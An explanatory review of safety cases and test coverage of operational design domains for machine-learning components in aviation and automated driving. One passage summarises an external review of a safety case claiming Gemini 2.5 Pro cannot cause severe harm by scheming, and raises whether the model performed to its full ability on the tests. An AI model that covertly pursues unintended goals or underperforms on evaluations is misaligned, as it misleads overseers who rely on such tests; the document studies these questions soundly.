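    - The tests are adequate. The evidence is that the test images are independent of the training images and include every viable combination. **Coverage supports the adequacy of the tests.**
    - The network passes the tests.
      - In heavy rain after dark, it found the sign in 485 of 500 frames.
        - In one of those frames, the sign was 46 metres away, and the network placed it within 0.4 metres of its true position.
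  - The detector performs equally well on the car's computer. The evidence is a set of integration tests.

Developers can calculate the coverage of the ODD before they train any network, so only the test results describe what the network does. Coverage is direct evidence for claims about the data, such as "every combination has images". For claims about the network's behaviour, it shows how much to trust the test results.

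*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) weighs a piece of evidence by asking whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a good network misses 1% of signs in heavy rain and a faulty one misses 30%, but the two perform equally well in all other conditions. If the test set contains no heavy rain, both networks are equally likely to pass, so a pass is no reason to think that the developers have the good one. With 20 independent images of signs in heavy rain, the good network has an 82% chance of finding every sign, and the faulty network has less than a 0.1% chance. A perfect score is now about 1,000 times as likely from the good network, so covering heavy rain makes that score strong evidence of good behaviour.

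Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in the argument templates that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They place two claims under each piece of evidence: that it appears to demonstrate the point, and that it is trustworthy. Poor coverage can undermine the second claim even when a test report supports the first.

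### Burton's causal model

AMLAS organises evidence by the stage that produces it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) organises it by its place in the chain of events that leads to harm. The chain begins with a cause, such as a training set without pictures of people carrying umbrellas. The cause leaves an insufficiency in the model, here a poor ability to recognise such people. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, such as a person with an umbrella stepping into the road. The model then makes an error and misses the person. If no later check catches the error, the system fails and the car may drive on.

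The aim of the safety case is to show that such failures are rare enough. Burton writes this as a condition on the probability that the system behaves acceptably:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here $I$ is the set of all possible inputs, and $P(i)$ is the probability of input $i$ in use. $A(i)$ means that $i$ satisfies the assumptions about the operating conditions, and $G(i)$ means that the output for $i$ satisfies the safety guarantees. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability of meeting the guarantees.

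Nobody can calculate the left-hand side exactly for something as complex as driving, because nobody knows the full distribution $P$. Developers instead measure the share of failures in a set of test inputs. This count gives every test the same weight, so Burton advises choosing inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the ODD. Burton calls the remaining step from the measurements to the real failure rate a "leap of faith", and combining different kinds of evidence is meant to make that step as small as possible.

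Burton sorts the evidence into four categories.

| Category | Example for a pedestrian detector | Role of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct measurement of the failure rate | Share of test sequences in which the system misses a pedestrian | A criterion for choosing the tests |
| 2. Evaluation of insufficiencies in the model | Whether small changes to an image cause errors, and whether errors occur in consecutive frames | A check that the search for weaknesses spans the operating conditions, or the inside of the network |
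| 3. Operation-time measures | Comparison with another sensor to find missed pedestrians | None, despite the term "diagnostic coverage" |
| 4. Design-time measures | A more balanced training set | A measure of how well the training set spans the ODD |

"Diagnostic coverage" in the third category is the share of a model's errors that the checks in operation detect. If a model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 images and the checks catch 90% of them, one error per 10,000 images gets through. Diagnostic coverage describes how well the checks work, whereas coverage of the ODD describes which conditions the data and tests have reached. A reader who sees "90% coverage" in a safety case needs to know which kind is meant.

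Coverage of the ODD matters at two points in Burton's chain. In training data, it helps rule out missing conditions as a cause of insufficiencies. In tests, it makes triggering conditions easier to find. Coverage cannot show that an insufficiency is absent, because a network may learn a condition badly even from many examples. Burton notes that a model can fit the training data too closely in some parts of the ODD and too loosely in others.

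The categories also depend on one another. If the checks in operation catch most false alarms but few missed pedestrians, the developers can accept more false alarms from the model in return for fewer misses. Burton argues that a single category is usually not convincing on its own, and that researchers who propose a method should show that it reduces safety-related failures. For coverage, they would have to show that networks with better-covered data and tests fail less often in use, which is harder than reporting a higher coverage percentage.

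### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater gives reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector misses most signs in fog. An undercutting defeater gives reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false, such as finding that nobody tested the detector in fog. Developers record each defeater in the argument and either answer it with new evidence, a changed design or a narrower claim, or explain why it does not apply.

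Some defeaters expose ordinary reasoning errors. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of a claim that a small drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. Even if the flights were independent and typical, a drone that fails on 3% of flights would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

The Adelard templates list defeaters likely to affect a learned component. For a sensor that uses machine learning, these include trials that leave out critical situations, data that lack diversity, and performance metrics that do not measure safety. Each entry has possible remedies, such as recreating known incidents or analysing the distribution of test cases when the trials may have missed critical situations. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues also held workshops in which outside experts looked for further defeaters, since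 the people who wrote an argument may not see its gaps.

Two defeaters are especially damaging to a claim of full coverage.

**A parameter is missing from the ODD.** The six features in the stop-sign example do not include the distance to the sign. A sign covers about a sixteenth as many pixels at 80 metres as at 20 metres, so it is probably much harder to recognise. The developers could fill all 1,728 combinations using only images of nearby signs and report 100% coverage.

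Suppose the detector finds 99% of signs closer than 60 metres but only 75% of those between 60 and 80 metres. A car approaching at a steady speed records a quarter of its frames in the farther range, so the detector finds the sign in 93% of frames, below the required 95%. But if only 5% of the test frames show signs in that range, the detector scores 97.8% and passes the test.

The missing parameter is at first an undercutting defeater, because it gives the developers a reason to doubt the 97.8% without proving the detector inadequate. Once they measure the 75%, they have a rebutting defeater. They can then collect more images of distant signs and retrain the network, or redesign the car so that it needs less than 80 metres to respond. They should also add distance to the grid, which would have 6,912 combinations if distance were divided into four ranges. Paterson and colleagues offer their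 six features only as an illustration and expect developers to justify the features they choose. Developers can look for a missing parameter by examining failures within a single cell of the grid. If the detector succeeds on some images in that cell and fails on others, something outside the grid may explain the difference.

**The cells are too coarse.** In the example, fog has four levels: none, low, medium and high. Suppose the high level runs from 0.3 to 0.6 on DeepCert's scale, and the detector works reliably up to 0.5 but not beyond. A third of the cell is unsafe. If the developers test one image from a random point in the cell, it has a two-in-three chance of falling in the safe part, where the detector would probably pass. They would then count the whole cell as covered and passed.

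Ten randomly placed images would all fall in the safe part less than 2% of the time. But the images may not be randomly placed, since test drivers may avoid the thickest fog. The developers could answer this defeater by splitting the cell at 0.5, testing both parts, and either improving the detector or removing the thicker fog from the ODD. If they removed it, a runtime monitor would have to recognise it. Splitting every cell would be impractical, because doubling the number of levels for all six features would produce more than 110,000 combinations. It makes more sense to split cells where the results change or a failure would be most serious. Even in a small cell, a few passed tests support a claim about the whole cell only if the network behaves smoothly between the tested images, an assumption that Dietterich's check examines.

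### Confirmation bias and false assurance

A large, well-organised argument can also hide danger. A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". Its author, Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* recounts his finding that it had missed the key dangers and become a paperwork exercise.

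The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the format encourages such failures. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful results in its favour. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a wider problem, in which many kinds of safety activity give people unjustified confidence.

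This bias can easily affect coverage figures. The team that reports the figure often chooses the parameters and the size of the cells, so it can raise coverage by merging two cells as well as by collecting more data. Even without intending to deceive anyone, an engineer can easily decide that a cell that is hard to fill was never important. An independent team could review the grid before data collection begins, and the developers could record and justify every later change.

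Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject objections that assume developers write a safety case only at the end of a project. The best practice is to begin it early, while developers can still change the design to fix a gap in the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan agree in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but complain that much of the work on safety cases for the most capable AI models concentrates on whether to deploy a finished model. The assumption that Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call false is therefore closer to the truth in that field.

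Another reply is to require developers to search for doubts. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers look for defeaters systematically and document them in the case. They also recommend countercases, which are full arguments that the system is not safe. External reviewers help too, but they usually work only periodically and mostly near the end. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares the arrangement to a trial, in which a biased defence is acceptable because a prosecutor argues the other side. This requires a capable prosecutor with access to the evidence, and a developer may be reluctant to provide the prosecutor or the access.

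Opinions differ on how far to take this approach. Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", which set out a system's dangers instead of the argument for its safety. A countercase is a less drastic change, since it challenges the safety case without replacing it. It is harder to establish whether any of these practices makes accidents less likely. Habli and colleagues treat the effectiveness of safety cases as an open question, and note that the same question applies to any safety activity.

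### How well published safety cases support their claims

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent review and covers 112 studies available by August 2025. Most of the safety cases make conditional claims, such as "safe for these users and these inputs", and support them with tests. The review found that comparisons often lack a clear standard. For example, a developer might claim that a new system is no worse than an old one without showing that the old one was safe.

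Many cases also do not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, or what it covers, so readers cannot tell whether a good test result applies to the whole claimed ODD or only a small part of it. At most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring in service. This is a serious gap for learned components, since their inputs can drift after testing. These results come from the published literature, but companies may have more detailed safety cases that they have not published.

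Feakins and colleagues found a more basic flaw in one published argument. It supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without a step explaining why that evidence is enough. In the shuttle example, this would be like concluding from six sets of test images that the detector meets its requirement, without stating that the shuttle will face only those six conditions.

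Barrett and colleagues examined a single case in more depth. Google DeepMind had argued that its general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company's two main claims were that such harm would require both exceptional stealth and awareness of the model's own situation, and that test results showed the model did not have enough of these abilities.

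The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the broader claims that the model lacked these abilities in real use. A coverage argument can have the same weakness when developers test a few points in each cell and make a claim about the whole ODD. The reviewers added that DeepMind had not shown that the model performed as well as it could on the tests.

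The reviewers also looked for rebutting defeaters, meaning evidence against the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither event involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute the claim because its estimated losses were at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

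The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. They praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and saw its gaps as typical of the field. Six people spent about four person-months in total on a single round of comments, with little access to DeepMind. Developers in a hurry to release a product would want a faster process, but Barrett and colleagues leave open whether one is possible.

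## Describing the conditions the system must handle

Coverage is measured as a fraction of the conditions listed in the operational design domain (ODD). A condition that developers leave out, such as fog in the shuttle's grid, isn't counted, so coverage can be high even when the ODD is incomplete.

### Parameters, ranges and impossible combinations

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters of an aircraft component's ODD into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as wind and air temperature, describe the surroundings. Operational parameters, such as speed and altitude, describe what the aircraft is doing. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working after a fault, such as a failed sensor.

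One example is a learned component for take-off. Two parameters describe its operating conditions. Altitude runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound, runs from 0 to 0.4. Some combinations cannot occur, such as Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. Engineers call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of the operational design domain (ODD), and the relations between parameters its ontology. Some ontologies also give each combination of values a probability, which helps in estimating failure rates.

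Relations between parameters change the coverage figure because they make some combinations impossible. Suppose a grid over altitude and Mach number has 20 cells, two of them impossible, and the data fill the other 18. Coverage is 90% if the developers count the impossible cells and 100% if they remove them. Removing them is right, provided they really are impossible.

The ranges can also be wrong. Kaakai and colleagues note that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The developers must then either restrict the component to other aircraft or raise the limit to Mach 0.5 and collect more data. If they have too few take-offs from runways below sea level, they can limit the trained model to altitudes of zero and above. The component around it must still handle the lower runways, perhaps by switching to a conventional function.

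A missing parameter is harder to notice. Suppose the developers record take-offs only in winter and fill all 18 possible cells. On a hot summer day, an aircraft can have the same altitude and Mach number, but its engines may produce less thrust, so the correct output may differ. Every summer take-off falls into a cell that already counts as covered, so coverage stays at 100%. If the developers add air temperature, divided into three ranges, the grid has 54 possible cells. The same winter data fill only 18 of them, so coverage drops to 33%.

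Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for inputs, like the summer take-offs, that fall inside the ODD only because it lacks a parameter that would exclude them. A runtime monitor that checks altitude and Mach number will not flag them. It might catch an output that is out of range, but a wrong output can also be within range. The developers' best chance of preventing these errors is to find the missing parameter before the system enters service.

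### Deriving the ODD from intended use

EASA requires an ODD but does not prescribe how to write one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for writing one and applies it to PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. Existing designs look up the advice in tables that are too large for current aircraft computers, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. The VCAS network advises pilots to climb or descend, and the HCAS network advises them to turn.

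The procedure starts from the concept of operations. The developers go through the environment layer by layer, list everything that could affect the whole system, and check the list against aviation standards. They then decide which items matter to each network. VCAS does not need latitude or longitude, because a vertical conflict is the same anywhere. Nor does it need each aircraft's altitude, only the difference between the two altitudes. The limit on that difference follows from other limits. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends toward it, both at 5,000 feet per minute, they close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. The table shows part of the result. The "intruder" is the other aircraft, which broadcasts its position by a radio system called ADS-B.

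| Attribute | Allowed values | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Type of intruder | Aeroplane | ADS-B |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | ADS-B |
| Altitude relative to own aircraft | −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Not stated |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | 0 to 60 seconds | Not stated |
| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds | Not stated |
| GPS error | None | GPS |

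The full table has a column for the distribution of each attribute, which EASA requires. The column is still blank except where an attribute has a single value, because the developers have not yet collected the data needed for the other distributions.

An expert's assumption can weaken a coverage claim. Werner and colleagues, for example, followed earlier research and set the pilot's reaction time to zero. Any data set built on that assumption covers the parameter completely, even though every real pilot's reaction time falls outside the allowed range.

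Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for HCAS with one that EASA's MLEAP project wrote for the same task, to show the value of a systematic procedure. The MLEAP version has six parameters, including the speeds of the aircraft and the distance between them. Werner and colleagues' version contains all six and adds others, such as how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice. It also restricts the intruder to aeroplanes. The MLEAP version has no parameter for the type of aircraft, so a data set could include or omit helicopters without affecting measured coverage.

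This comparison suggests an easy check, in which two teams separately write an ODD for the same function and then compare their lists. Each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations to test, so a longer list is not necessarily better. Two teams with similar training may also overlook the same thing.

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the table format also cannot express a condition that links several parameters, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules. It can only list the widest range of each parameter, so the coverage denominator still includes impossible combinations.

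### Making the description checkable and manageable

A formal language can express such links and let a computer check them. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses Apple's configuration language, Pkl, to turn the structure of ISO 34503 into a template that developers fill in for a particular vehicle. ISO 34503 is an international standard for describing the ODD of automated vehicles. In the paper's example, the template allows speed limits up to 30. If a developer enters 31, the program rejects the file and shows which rule was broken and on which line. Roads with lorries need lanes wider than 2.6 metres, so the template accepts only widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres. It has no default driving side, so the developer must specify one.

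The paper rates its own approach as fully meeting five of its eight criteria and only partly meeting the other three, which concern readability for human reviewers, the management of safety requirements, and links to test tools. For example, Pkl has no built-in version control, so developers need another tool to trace changes.

A checker of this kind catches inconsistencies but not omissions. It can reject a speed limit of 31 because someone wrote a rule about speed limits, but it cannot detect that fog is missing if nobody thought of fog. Developers can limit the harm from omissions by deciding in advance how to treat unlisted conditions. A permissive ODD includes everything it does not explicitly exclude, whereas a restrictive ODD, which Skoglund and colleagues chose, includes only what it lists. If everyone forgets fog, the vehicle may drive in it untested under a permissive ODD but not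 under a restrictive one, although it still needs some way to recognise fog.

Even a precise ODD may be too large to test. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, start with a very small part of the ODD, which they call a micro-ODD, and plan to build a mosaic of them. Their system is a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a rail yard. Its first task is to drive from one track to another in a simulated copy of a yard in Munich, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divide the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout becomes more complex.

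No list of possible obstacles, such as animals, people and lost objects, can ever be complete, so the researchers use cubes instead. The smallest cube has edges of 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must recognise, and the largest has edges of 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. There are eight arrangements of track and obstacle, each tested with six sizes of cube and once without a cube, which gives 56 tests.

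The locomotive's software generally detected cubes smaller than 2 metres. It detected cubes of around 2 metres only intermittently and missed larger ones altogether, because its default settings did not group so many laser points into one object. A tester who assumed that small obstacles were the hard cases might not have found this fault. The software also stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track, because its digital map represented 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points and put the curves in the wrong place.

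The cubes make the list of obstacles complete only if detection depends solely on an obstacle's size and position. That is plausible here, because the obstacle detector groups laser points by a fixed rule rather than one learned from data. A neural network that processes camera images may also respond to colour, texture and shape, so its success with a grey cube would be weak evidence that it could detect a deer. Schäfer and Cichon present the cubes as a possible but unproven way around the completeness problem. Full coverage of a micro-ODD also provides no evidence about the rest of the mosaic, such as the same yard at night.

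### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Experts struggle most with the relations between parameters, especially when these depend on something as complex as weather. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by calculating the ODD from conditions that a system has already encountered.

Their method treats each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate per parameter, and places a kernel around it. A kernel is a function that gives a score of 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a recorded condition $x_i$, the score of another condition $x$ is

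$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the kernel along each parameter. A condition one width from the point scores 0.61, and a condition three widths away scores 0.01. Points with close neighbours get wide kernels, which cover the gaps between them. With 1,000 recorded conditions, the widest kernel is about 2.6 times the median distance between nearest neighbours. Isolated points get narrow kernels, so that one odd measurement does not add a large region to the ODD.

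A condition may lie near several recorded ones, so the method combines the local scores:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If three kernels give local scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. Several moderate scores can combine into a high one, but the combined score never exceeds 1. The condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold.

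To set the threshold, the developers hold back some of the recorded conditions and score them. If they hold back 999 and are willing to exclude 10% of valid conditions by mistake, they set the threshold at the 100th-lowest score. The probability that the next valid condition scores below the threshold is then at most 10%, as long as that condition comes from the same process as the held-back ones. This guarantee does not limit how often invalid conditions are included by mistake.

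If the developers know of conditions outside the ODD, they can use them to correct the boundary. They choose a maximum score for these outside points, such as 0.01. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest score, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every outside point is at or below the maximum. For example, an outside point one width from a single recorded condition scores 0.61. Each halving of the entries of $\Sigma_i$ lowers the score, to 0.37, 0.14, 0.02 and finally 0.0003. The process provably ends, but it limits the score only at the known outside points, so an unmarked unsafe region may remain in the ODD.

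The same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of their order, so a reviewer can reproduce the result. A neural network trained to recognise the ODD's boundary would not guarantee this, and it would also need its own ODD.

### How well the data-driven ODD matches a known one

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on VCAS and HCAS, for which earlier research had defined the operating ranges. They generated a million test conditions for each system. About half were random points from those ranges, slightly enlarged, and the rest were recorded conditions with small random changes. In the table, precision is the share of accepted conditions that are in the known ODD, and recall is the share of test conditions in the known ODD that the method accepts.

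| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions used | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Precision if the method accepted everything | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision of the method, at every threshold | Above 99% | Above 99% |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Recall at the threshold for 10% wrongful exclusions | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method therefore almost never accepts a condition outside the known ODD, but it leaves out more than a third of the conditions inside. According to Christensen and colleagues, it misses them because no conditions were recorded in large parts of the known ODD. More records of the same kind would not help, since a random selection of 5,000 VCAS records gave practically the same recall as all 622,110.

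The known ODDs in this test are simple ranges with no relations between parameters, so they do not test the method's main promise. Researchers came closer to testing it in another experiment, where they removed a region from the VCAS data in which the two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They checked how often different methods wrongly accepted held-out conditions from this region. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, accepted 54.7%. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it could also use points known to lie outside.

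The results are less reassuring when there are many parameters and little data. In an artificial test with five parameters and 1,000 recorded conditions, the kernel method accepted 86.4% of conditions outside the domain at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Thresholds set from held-back data worked much better, excluding at least 93.6% of outside conditions across three artificial domains, including the one with five parameters. Developers who use the method therefore need enough data for both the kernels and the threshold.

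### What recorded data cannot reveal

If developers derive an ODD from their data and then measure the same data's coverage of it, coverage will be close to 100% by construction. In the VCAS test, the gap was visible only because a separate description of the ODD existed. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that without an independent reference, their method cannot establish that an ODD is appropriate. The derived ODD will include any dangerous conditions in the records and omit valid conditions that were never recorded.

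The method can still show where data are sparse, because it gives low scores to conditions that fall between two clusters of recorded ones. But the conditions in an empty region may be impossible, like standing still at 15,000 feet, or just unrecorded, like the summer take-offs. The data look the same in both cases, so someone has to use knowledge from outside the data to decide which it is.

A parameter that never varies in the data is a worse problem. In every VCAS record, the intruder flies level, with a vertical speed of zero. A constant value cannot distinguish one condition from another, so the researchers drop the parameter before calculating the ODD. The known ODD in the test omits it too, so the high precision is not evidence of how well the method handles climbing or descending intruders. The expert ODD by Werner and colleagues includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 5,000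 feet per minute. A monitor built on the data-driven ODD could accept such an encounter because its other parameters resemble those in the data.

The two methods are more useful together. Experts can write their ODD before they see the derived one, then compare the two. Recorded conditions outside the experts' ODD may expose a wrong limit, as with the cargo aircraft. Parts of the experts' ODD that are missing from the derived one show where to collect data or which combinations to rule out. Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support experts, not replace them. Werner and colleagues are unsure whether EASA would accept an ODD specified from collected data, as they read its guidance as calling for one derived from requirements. They recommend searching existing data for new parameters but not defining the ODD from data alone.

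### When people and models divide the world differently

Even an ODD drawn from data uses parameters that people chose to record. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid object that these parameters may not match the distinctions a learned component makes. People describe a street in terms of buildings, vehicles and weather, but a network receives an array of numbers, and its errors may depend on patterns in those numbers that the ODD does not describe.

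The paper's example is an image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. An ODD could list buildings, buses, light and weather, and the tests could cover every combination, without including such a painted wall. An animal classifier that relies on snow in the background has the same problem if its ODD lists animals and poses but not backgrounds. The paper also cites the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which the automated car kept reclassifying a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about her path. The paper argues that a more detailed human description will "plug a few more holes" but may also create false confidence.

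The objection is strongest for networks that process images or sound. It is weaker for VCAS, whose inputs are the same kinds of numbers that its ODD lists, such as relative altitude and vertical speed. VCAS's performance may still change abruptly at a point where the experts saw no reason to draw a boundary.

Werner and colleagues address part of the problem by translating each parameter into what the component's sensors perceive. They also recommend identifying the concepts that a network needs for its task and those that could mislead it. But they concede that developers often do not know which features of the data matter most to the network.

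Ryan and McDermid propose to investigate the trained model. Developers would first use a human-written ODD to design and train it, then probe it to find the conditions in which it works. They would describe the conditions in which it fails in terms that safety engineers can use, and look for ways to protect the whole system, such as a monitor for those conditions. For example, the network might handle fog well but fail on a certain kind of mural, so only the mural would need special treatment. The developers would retrain the model only if a failure was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it.

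The proposal is still only an outline, and its authors are unsure whether it is feasible. Translating a network's internal features into real-world conditions is difficult, and developers would have to reassess the model's domain after each substantial update. The search itself can also be incomplete, because probing finds only the gaps that the chosen inputs expose.

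## Measuring how much of the operating conditions has been tested

With a written operational design domain (ODD), developers can divide the operating conditions into cells and count how many their data and tests have reached. Deciding which cells to include is harder than counting them, because the same data can give a very different percentage on a different grid.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 guidance sets separate coverage objectives for the data and for the trained model. Under objective DM-07, developers verify that each data set is complete. EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into hypercubes, cells with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each cell. The developers choose how finely to divide each parameter, and EASA sets no minimum count. Drawing on the MLEAP project, EASA warns that assessing completeness takes several methods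 and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

Under DM-08, developers confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not say what level is necessary, so each project has to set and defend its own. Developers can start this check early but can complete it only after verifying the model on its final hardware.

Under LM-16, developers confirm that they have evaluated the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and IMP-12 repeats this for the component on its final hardware. This wording could mean examining performance against every two parameters together, or it could mean pairwise coverage, in which every pair of parameter values appears in at least one test. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and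 colleagues, 2026) takes it to mean pairwise coverage.

EASA calls all these details "anticipated" means of compliance, so they may change, possibly through NPA 2025-07, the first proposal for formal rules. EASA's summary of that proposal describes a general framework for trustworthy AI and does not mention coverage. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) also calls the framework generic. In September 2026, EASA still listed the third issue of its concept paper as "proposed", so the 2024 issue is the latest finished version. DLR's researchers were still designing their methods around its objectives in August 2026.

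### DLR's method for counting cells

EASA's guidance leaves a gap between a list of parameters and a demonstration that tests have covered them. Stefani and colleagues at DLR propose to fill it with a fixed sequence of steps:

1. Group related parameters. Developers might merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter. This reduces the number of combinations but can hide a distinction that matters, such as the one between heavy rain and heavy snow. The researchers recommend temporarily splitting merged parameters again to check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.
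2. Analyse the dependencies between parameters. Some follow exactly from physics, such as how far an aircraft can climb in ten seconds. Others, such as the link between season and visibility, have to be estimated from data, and a correlation in the data may not reflect a real cause.
3. Define constraints, which remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Developers keep a combination if they are unsure. They can remove one for being merely improbable only if the certification authority agrees.
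4. Divide each parameter into ranges, with narrower ranges where a small change has more effect on safety. The method does not yet handle parameters whose values have no natural order, such as the type of the other aircraft.
5. Calculate coverage, the share of cells with at least one data point from a test scenario.
6. List the empty cells, turn each into the settings for a new test, run the tests and count again.

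If $\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the set of cells left after the constraints, the coverage ratio is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced, covered}}|}{|\mathcal{B}_{\text{reduced}}|}$$

The developers repeat the cycle until the ratio is exactly 1, so they must test even unlikely combinations. Estimating how likely each combination is therefore does not reduce the testing required. Developers can use such estimates only to decide which combinations to test first or to support a request to leave some out.

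The DLR rule that every cell must be covered is stricter than EASA's guidance. EASA asks for a "necessary level" in the data and for pairs in the performance tests. The DLR rule is weaker than LM-16, however, because a cell counts as covered even if the network gives the wrong answer there. Stefani and colleagues compare this with a model of conventional software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions. The researchers suggest inserting faults to find out whether the tests catch them.

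### The collision-avoidance example

Stefani and colleagues demonstrate the method on VerticalCAS (VCAS), a network that advises pilots to climb or descend. VCAS has only five input parameters, so they skip the grouping step.

| Parameter | Limits | Ranges at first | Ranges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
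| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |
| Total cells | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

Each altitude range is 30 feet deep, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. The full grid has more than 55 million cells. The researchers reduce the intruder's vertical speed to a single value because the intruder flies level in every simulation. They also merge the nine previous advisories because these do not describe the aircraft's positions and movements. These two changes remove 99.7% of the cells.

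Two constraints then shrink the grid further. One is a limit on altitude. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest approach. The intruder is level, so only the pilot's own aircraft can close the vertical gap, and its top vertical speed is 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With $\tau$ seconds left, it can close at most $53.3\tau$ feet. The largest gap in feet that can still become a conflict is therefore

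$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1{,}500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau)$$

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, and the method removes cells beyond it. The limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, when $\tau = (1{,}500 - 100)/53.3$, or about 26 seconds. With more time left than that, the method keeps every altitude in the grid.

The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, such as when the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together, the two constraints reduce the number of cells by 60.2%, to 76,416.

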